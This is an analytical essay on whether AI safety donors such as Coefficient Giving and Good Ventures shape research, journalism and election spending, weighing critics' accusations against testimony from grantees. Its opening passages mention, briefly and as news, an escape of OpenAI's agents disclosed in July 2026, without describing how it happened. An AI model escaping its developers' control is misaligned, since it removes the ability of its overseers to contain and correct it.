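The foundation also objects to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, because its chief executive has supported open borders and because it works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. The chief executive's views on immigration don't show whether METR's tests are accurate. RAND's dependence on federal money is also hard to reconcile with other critics' suspicion that private donors control its work. To show that these people form a system, the foundation would need a case in which one of them acted for another, such as a donor choosing which incident a journalist covered.

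In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. Wang claims they exploited the escape of OpenAI's agents, an open letter by AI company employees called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Coxon's resignation. The article appeared in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Sacks once edited.

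Wang's records are better than the foundation's, and many are easy to check. They include campaign finance filings, LinkedIn pages, accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum and nonprofits' own lists of funders. OpenAI disclosed the escape on 21 July 2026. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, each introduced an AI bill. On 28 July about 1,300 employees signed the letter, which two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise.

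The connections Wang draws between the names are weak. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025, and Longview had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. But the fund collapsed in 2022, so its grant isn't evidence about what Hedley did in 2026. Steven Adler, another Guidelight leader, donated in April to a political committee funded mostly by a group that Anthropic backs. This suggests that Adler and Anthropic have similar political aims. Adler also used to work on safety at OpenAI, which could by itself explain why he would want a slowdown.

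The evidence about Congress has a similar weakness. Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Lieu's campaign committee and first for Obernolte's. US law forbids companies from giving directly to federal candidates, so these rankings combine donations from employees and company political committees. Introducing a bill in two days suggests that someone had already prepared the text, and Obernolte's was a new version of an existing bill. But congressional offices often keep bills ready until an event makes them popular.

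People certainly coordinated the letter, since collecting 1,300 signatures takes organisation, and the nonprofits' help was public. "Premeditated" is a much stronger claim. Proving it would take messages or a campaign plan from before 21 July showing that the organisers intended to exploit such an event. A shared donor is weak evidence of a plan because Coefficient Giving funds so much of the field that almost any group organising a letter on AI safety will have some link to it.

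### Investigating the accusers

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, asked the same question about the critics. Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for more accountability from AI companies, and published the analysis in Model Republic, one of the group's projects. With the help of AI tools, Johnston used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that attacked safety advocates. Johnston then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including the claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

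All nine rose sharply after Coxon's resignation. The most active accounts included the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy, and the White House. Johnston argues that people with industry links largely generated and amplified the backlash, and that the accusers could therefore also be accused of running a paid campaign.

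Johnston is more careful than Wang about rival explanations. He or she concedes that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism, and names heavy posters with no known industry ties, including some on the left who think the fears are industry hype. But a sudden rise in attacks after a huge news story would be expected whether the critics coordinated or each reacted to the news independently. Johnston also collected posts by searching for the attacks, so the sample can't show whether safety advocates were posting in equally tight bursts. Running the same search on supporters of Coxon would have provided a useful comparison.

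*Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a later investigation by Philip Dowdell on the same site, Model Republic, has much better evidence of payment. Dowdell traced shortened links in influencers' posts. Many passed through a tracking address that he connects to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks and other actions. He found more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to promote articles about AI, in at least two dozen campaigns. Most of the articles favoured the industry or attacked its critics, and only three took a cautious line on AI. Few of the posts were labelled as advertising.

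Dowdell published the data and asked for comment. Urban Legend declined, and three websites that had carried promoted articles did not respond. The links are good evidence that a marketing firm ran the campaigns, but not good evidence of who hired it. However, one post disclosed a client, Build American AI, which is connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Innovation Council Action's connection is weaker, partly because it rests on campaigns that promoted articles by the group's adviser Jordan Schachtel.

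Safety groups also seek support from influencers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, has worked with creators on videos such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". A fair study of paid persuasion would look for undisclosed payments on both sides.

### Both sides' election money

Election spending is easier to trace because American campaigns and political committees have to report it. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. It had more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and other technology investors, and aimed to discourage regulation of AI. A rival network, Public First, followed within months. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave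 Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

By October 2026 the side that wanted regulation was spending more. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates from both parties. Curi doesn't say who compiled the figure, so it is hard to check. In a reply included in the article, Leading the Future said that anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition, because a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate.

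Two days later, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million. After the election, *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) totalled the spending of AI-focused super PACs from Transformer's database of federal filings.

| Count | Industry side | Pro-regulation side |
|---|---|---|
| Curi, mid-October: groups and individual donors | Not given | $48M |
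| Hashim and Irwin, mid-October: Leading the Future and affiliates | $28.4M | Not given |
| Gage, 6 November: AI-focused super PACs | $27.9M | $44.4M |

The later industry total is slightly lower than the earlier one, so the two counts must cover different things. Gage's second figure also combines safety committees with "AI populists", who campaign against the industry for broader reasons. Even so, the industry side spent tens of millions of dollars, as did the safety side that it accuses of being a billionaires' plot.

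Most of the named donors are company executives, investors and researchers, not foundations, and American charities can't legally support candidates. One donor, Jacob Eliosoff, runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community. He told Curi that he started giving because he feared that the industry-funded Leading the Future would frighten politicians into silence.

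The spending did not reliably buy results. The two networks together spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a candidate in a New York Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million of that opposing him, so the other network spent about $13 million supporting him, if the two counts are comparable. Bores lost, and the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

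All 11 candidates targeted by the populist committees lost in the general election, but the committees may not have caused these losses. Voters also decided against the industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, which suggests that many had already turned against it. The committees may also have picked opponents who were likely to lose.

### Who pays the reporters

Much of this information comes from journalists whose own funders have an interest in it. Transformer, which published the Utah filing and runs the campaign finance database, describes itself as an "editorially-independent project" of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, part of a database of AI safety grants, shows that Tarbell has received about $26 million since 2022, 89% from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Jaan Tallinn.

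Tarbell gives its journalism fellows three months of training and a nine-month newsroom placement, and pays their salaries. It also awards grants for single stories. In October 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported a new Tarbell fund for newsrooms and independent projects. The fund's first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a National Public Radio video podcast, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

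The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat. Its examples also complicate the accusation, because most are present harms, the kind of issue donors are accused of crowding out. They include deepfakes, bigotry in AI models, data centres' energy use and chatbots that might encourage self-harm.

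The newspaper printed a reply from Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, who said that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. It also offered a partial alternative explanation, that negative headlines attract more readers. It credited NBC News with telling readers that the Future of Life Institute helps fund Tarbell when NBC's fellow wrote about OpenAI's legal tactics against critics, including the institute.

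Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* is much more hostile. It calls Tarbell an "influence operation", while admitting that no public memo shows Tarbell giving reporters orders. Its best argument is that a funder who chooses which stories to pay for doesn't need to edit them. Tarbell says that independent judges score grant applications and that its staff never see a story before publication, but the staff decide when the judges disagree. The argument is fair, though Dossier offers no evidence that the grants changed newsrooms' coverage.

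The article in Dossier, Schachtel's newsletter, takes Tarbell's defence from Tarbell's website and includes no interview with anyone there. It notes that funded stories carry a line naming Tarbell, though a reader would have to look further to find Coefficient Giving. The article discloses nothing about its own funding or about Innovation Council Action. If Schachtel was already advising the group when the article appeared, it should have said so. Some of the websites in Dowdell's investigation disclosed more. Trending Politics, for example, labelled four of its five promoted articles as sponsored, although most of the influencers who shared them did not label their posts.

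AI companies also pay for journalism. OpenAI has promised another $10 million to the Lenfest Institute's AI fellowships for newsrooms, half in cash and half in credits for its own products, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026). The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) criticises technology companies for "capturing media through grantmaking" and for promoting stories about extinction. The center gives each of its nine fellows up to $25,000 to investigate subjects such as surveillance, data centres and governments' use of AI.

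## Testimony from inside the field

People who give or receive grants in the field know things that tax filings don't record, such as which proposals a grantmaker discouraged in conversation. Most also have a stake, usually a grant they want to keep or a grievance about one they lost.

### The funder's account of its own impact

Coefficient Giving has a team for what it calls capacity-building, which means getting more talented people to work on preventing catastrophes. The team's 11 staff make up a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking capacity, and they gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The team's biggest grantees include 80,000 Hours, Tarbell, university groups, and MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors.

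One of the team's grantmakers argues that people in the field still underrate this work, because someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety nearly doubles their own lifetime contribution. The argument holds only if people can be persuaded, and the evidence for that comes mainly from two surveys, in 2020 and 2023, of people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. In 2023, 329 respondents each listed, without prompting, the four biggest influences on their careers, and 60% named a programme or organisation that the team funded. They named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruist conferences (12%).

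Like the reporting on campus clubs, the survey misses students who joined a group and then did something else, so it can't show how often joining one changes a student's plans. People may also credit the club where they made their friends for a decision they would have made anyway.

The grantmaker also collected career stories from people whose work seemed especially valuable. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and later began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for AI safety work. The first grant in his story came in 2022. He joined MATS the next year and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The money probably affected when he founded Apollo more than whether he worked on AI safety. Another contributor, who had received a career grant and a fellowship, wrote: "I probably would've eventually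 found my way into AI governance work regardless." The programmes had made this person useful much sooner. That is a benefit, but bringing someone into the field two years early is worth much less than the whole career that the grantmaker counts in its calculations.

This testimony is strong evidence of what the funder paid for, since the funder names the programmes and the sums. It is weaker evidence of what the money achieved, because the grantmaker was trying to recruit people into capacity-building and concedes having focused on successes. Critics such as Weiss-Blatt also have a reason to make the donors look powerful, so their agreement with the funder about the money's effects is weaker support than it seems. Coefficient Giving goes further than most critics in one respect, by telling its grantmakers that their job includes helping to start organisations they think should exist.

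### Seventeen interviews

If donors had bought agreement, the people working in the field they funded should agree with one another. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published in 2024 by the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, offers some evidence on this. Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer asked 17 experts what they expected from AI, what the field should do and what mistakes it had made.

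The interviewer chose people partly at random and partly for seniority, ease of access, and a range of opinions and backgrounds. The 17 interviewees included FAR.AI's own chief executive, Adam Gleave, and Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on technical AI research. Nobody from MIRI was available, although many interviewees criticised it.

They disagreed on many points. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be much like the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Seven broadly accepted the usual story of catastrophe, in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes control, while two rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions. Their lists of mistakes also varied.

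| Mistake | People who named it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract argument | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the public | 6 |
| Helping to bring the leading AI companies into existence | 5 |
| Deferring to a few prominent thinkers | 4 |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Neglecting public opinion and policy | 3 |

These are minimum figures, because not every subject came up in every interview. Of the eight who complained of insularity, two said the field had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics and two wanted more contact with universities. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law, thought researchers misunderstood human values because they didn't consult social scientists. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, came closest to a complaint about funders. He thought the field sought power too eagerly, and one of his examples was that it favoured giving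 jobs and grants to people who already worried about AI.

Everyone interviewed accepted the existential risk to some degree, so the interviews can't show how the field treats people who reject it. Such a group should hold more uniform views than the public or the AI profession, but its members still disagreed about what the danger was and what to do about it, which is evidence against a single doctrine handed down by donors. The interviewer was looking for variety, so the interviews don't show how common each view is. They also suggest that grantees can criticise the field openly. Gleave, whose organisation runs events that Coefficient funds, said that the AI safety community "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

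### Insularity as academics see it

University researchers were wary of the field for years. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, told Transformer (which Coefficient also funds) that until quite recently most academics had dismissed it as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra of Harvard's Kempner Institute compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Similarly, a computer science professor whom Taillandier and colleagues interviewed avoided the subject for fear of losing ordinary grants.

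Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal parts, is the best example of money and fashion affecting research. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers ignored mainstream conferences and rediscovered known methods. Yet some of them took up interpretability work of this kind themselves. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and blamed "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

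If Hendrycks is right, grantmakers' tastes changed what researchers studied, as the claim of philanthropic influence requires. But he names a company's leaders before grantmakers, and students were pushing in the same direction, with applications to MATS rising roughly twentyfold in three years. Separating the effect of grants from that of fashion would require asking the academics who switched topics what they would have worked on otherwise.

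Researchers in the field often publish outside journals for reasons that don't involve donors. Hobbhahn said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". In 2023, Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy.

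The clearest account in Transformer of researchers not proposing certain projects involves a company, OpenAI. A former employee, who asked for anonymity, described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications. "It definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on," he said. Some researchers move to donor-funded nonprofits to escape such restrictions, and philanthropy has widened the range of subjects they can study.

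### Cremer's attempt at reform

Carla Zoe Cremer, a student at Oxford, made a similar complaint about donors. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), she and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticised existential-risk researchers for relying on one "techno-utopian" approach, whose idea of a good future many people might not share. Cremer thought that people who disagree about which risks are worth taking should settle the matter through a fair political process.

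In a forum post also titled *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that senior scholars had privately tried to stop the paper's publication. They feared that criticising central figures in effective altruism would cost them grants from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Their fear is understandable, since the paper reported that Open Philanthropy had given more than $14 million to Bostrom's institute at Oxford. But Cremer said she and Kemp didn't know whether the fear was justified.

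Funders responded in the comments. One grantmaker promised not to hold the paper against its authors or their institutions. Another wrote that whoever had predicted retaliation "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and William MacAskill offered to help fund critical work. These assurances may be sincere, but they don't solve the problem, because scholars act on what they expect funders to do. Fear of retaliation made this paper harder to publish but didn't stop it. It came out in its 28th version, after more than 20 people had reviewed it. One reader thought it asserted several of its main points without arguing for them. If so, reviewers also had a reason to object that was unrelated to money.

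Cremer described what happened next in Vox's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023). About a dozen people thanked her privately for speaking up or admitted that they had been afraid to. One person on the movement's forum wrote that after criticising the system, "someone decided I was a troublemaker that should not be funded". This is the essay's only report of actual retaliation, and nobody can check it because it identifies neither the funder nor the project. Other critics in the movement have pointed out that a chilling effect leaves few examples because the work never appears, but this also means that a lack of examples can't count in favour of the claim.

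In February 2022 Cremer took a list of reforms to MacAskill. A version she circulated to funders, *EA Structural Reforms*, proposed that every effective altruist institution halve its dependence on the movement's money within five years. It also proposed protecting whistleblowers and publishing funders' conflicts of interest. Groups of randomly chosen members would review a grant committee's decisions, and the movement would use small pots of money to test different ways of deciding grants collectively. According to Cremer, MacAskill told her that the leaders had a range of opinions, and nobody adopted any of her suggestions.

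The essay's most concrete evidence about priorities is a document leaked to Cremer in 2019. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism had drafted a system for scoring people who came to its conferences, which gave points for intelligence only above an IQ of 120. People working on poverty or climate change scored low, while those working on AI or for the movement's own organisations scored highest. The man responsible for the system told Cremer that the Centre had dropped it. The draft shows that some staff considered ranking recruits by their chosen cause, though not who received grants.

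Cremer was a disappointed reformer writing weeks after FTX's collapse had made her warnings look prescient, a time that favored a hostile reading of the movement. But the main funder later agreed with her about dependence.

### Projects that lost a funder

In 2024 Good Ventures, which supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, stopped funding a handful of subjects that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Open Philanthropy announced the change in *An update from Good Ventures* and acknowledged that relying so heavily on one funder was "a structural risk". It said its staff had been interested in funding research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, for example, but could no longer pursue it because Good Ventures wouldn't pay for it.

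Moskovitz took part in the discussion that followed, where his comments now appear as anonymous. He wrote that he hoped someone else, with time to defend the work in public, would fund research on digital minds. Rethink Priorities, a research group, reported in the thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures...* that it had probably lost significant money for work on digital sentience, though it called this estimate speculative. It had found some replacement money but no long-term commitments. On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was open to the subject again and would also consider more proposals on right-of-centre AI policy.

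This is the best-documented case of a donor narrowing the field, because the donor itself confirms that its staff wanted to explore a question and couldn't. But the effect was limited, since some of the research received other funding and the donor later changed course.

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. In the discussion of *An update from Good Ventures*, he wrote that he had largely stopped working on Lightspeed Grants, a project meant to help donors other than Jaan Tallinn give money to important causes, because Open Philanthropy cut its support for everything Lightcone did except LessWrong. He said Open Philanthropy's staff had also discouraged the work in conversation for years, though he conceded that it wasn't crazy to expect Tallinn to pay. Moskovitz's reply is stronger evidence than another grantee's complaint would be, because he is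 the donor. He apologised for any discouragement and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for time lost in finding more funders. He also accepted Habryka's report that his decisions had had a chilling effect, which he said he hadn't intended.

Lightcone later lost the LessWrong money too. In *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Pollock quotes Lightcone's explanation that Good Ventures would no longer support almost any "rationality community building", and that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff nonetheless thought LessWrong well worth funding. If so, the donor's wishes prevailed over its own experts' judgement. But Lightcone was describing other people's opinions while appealing for money.

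Habryka blames Moskovitz's concern for his own reputation. In the 2025 podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he said that from about 2023 a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode and sent a written reply. One listener, who admitted knowing little of the background, thought Moskovitz more likely objected on moral grounds to views about race in the rationalist community.

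Current grantees tend to deny that donors direct them, as RAND and Tarbell did when reporters asked. They know their own projects better than outsiders do, but they would risk their funding by saying otherwise. Habryka had already lost his funding, so he could complain more freely but also had more reason to complain.

The Center for AI Policy closed after losing its funding. It had lobbied Congress for strict AI laws, including licences and independent evaluations, and its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides in two years. In a 2025 appeal, its director, Jason Green-Lowe, had written that traditional donors would not fund it and that it would have to close within 30 days unless it found more money. A former employee's post-mortem, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, blames funders for preferring research to advocacy and estimates that advocacy gets less than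 3% of AI safety money, though the author gives a range of 1% to 15%. The author also reports that people familiar with the funders mostly blamed the group's own mistakes, such as hiring too quickly.

The closure is some evidence against the suspicion that Open Philanthropy was using its money to push licensing through Congress. The group had openly asked Congress for licensing, yet it ran out of money, and Open Philanthropy's public records showed no grant to it. A government relations specialist suggested that coverage such as Politico's had made it riskier for prominent donors to support federal policy work, but didn't know whether this had affected the group's funders.
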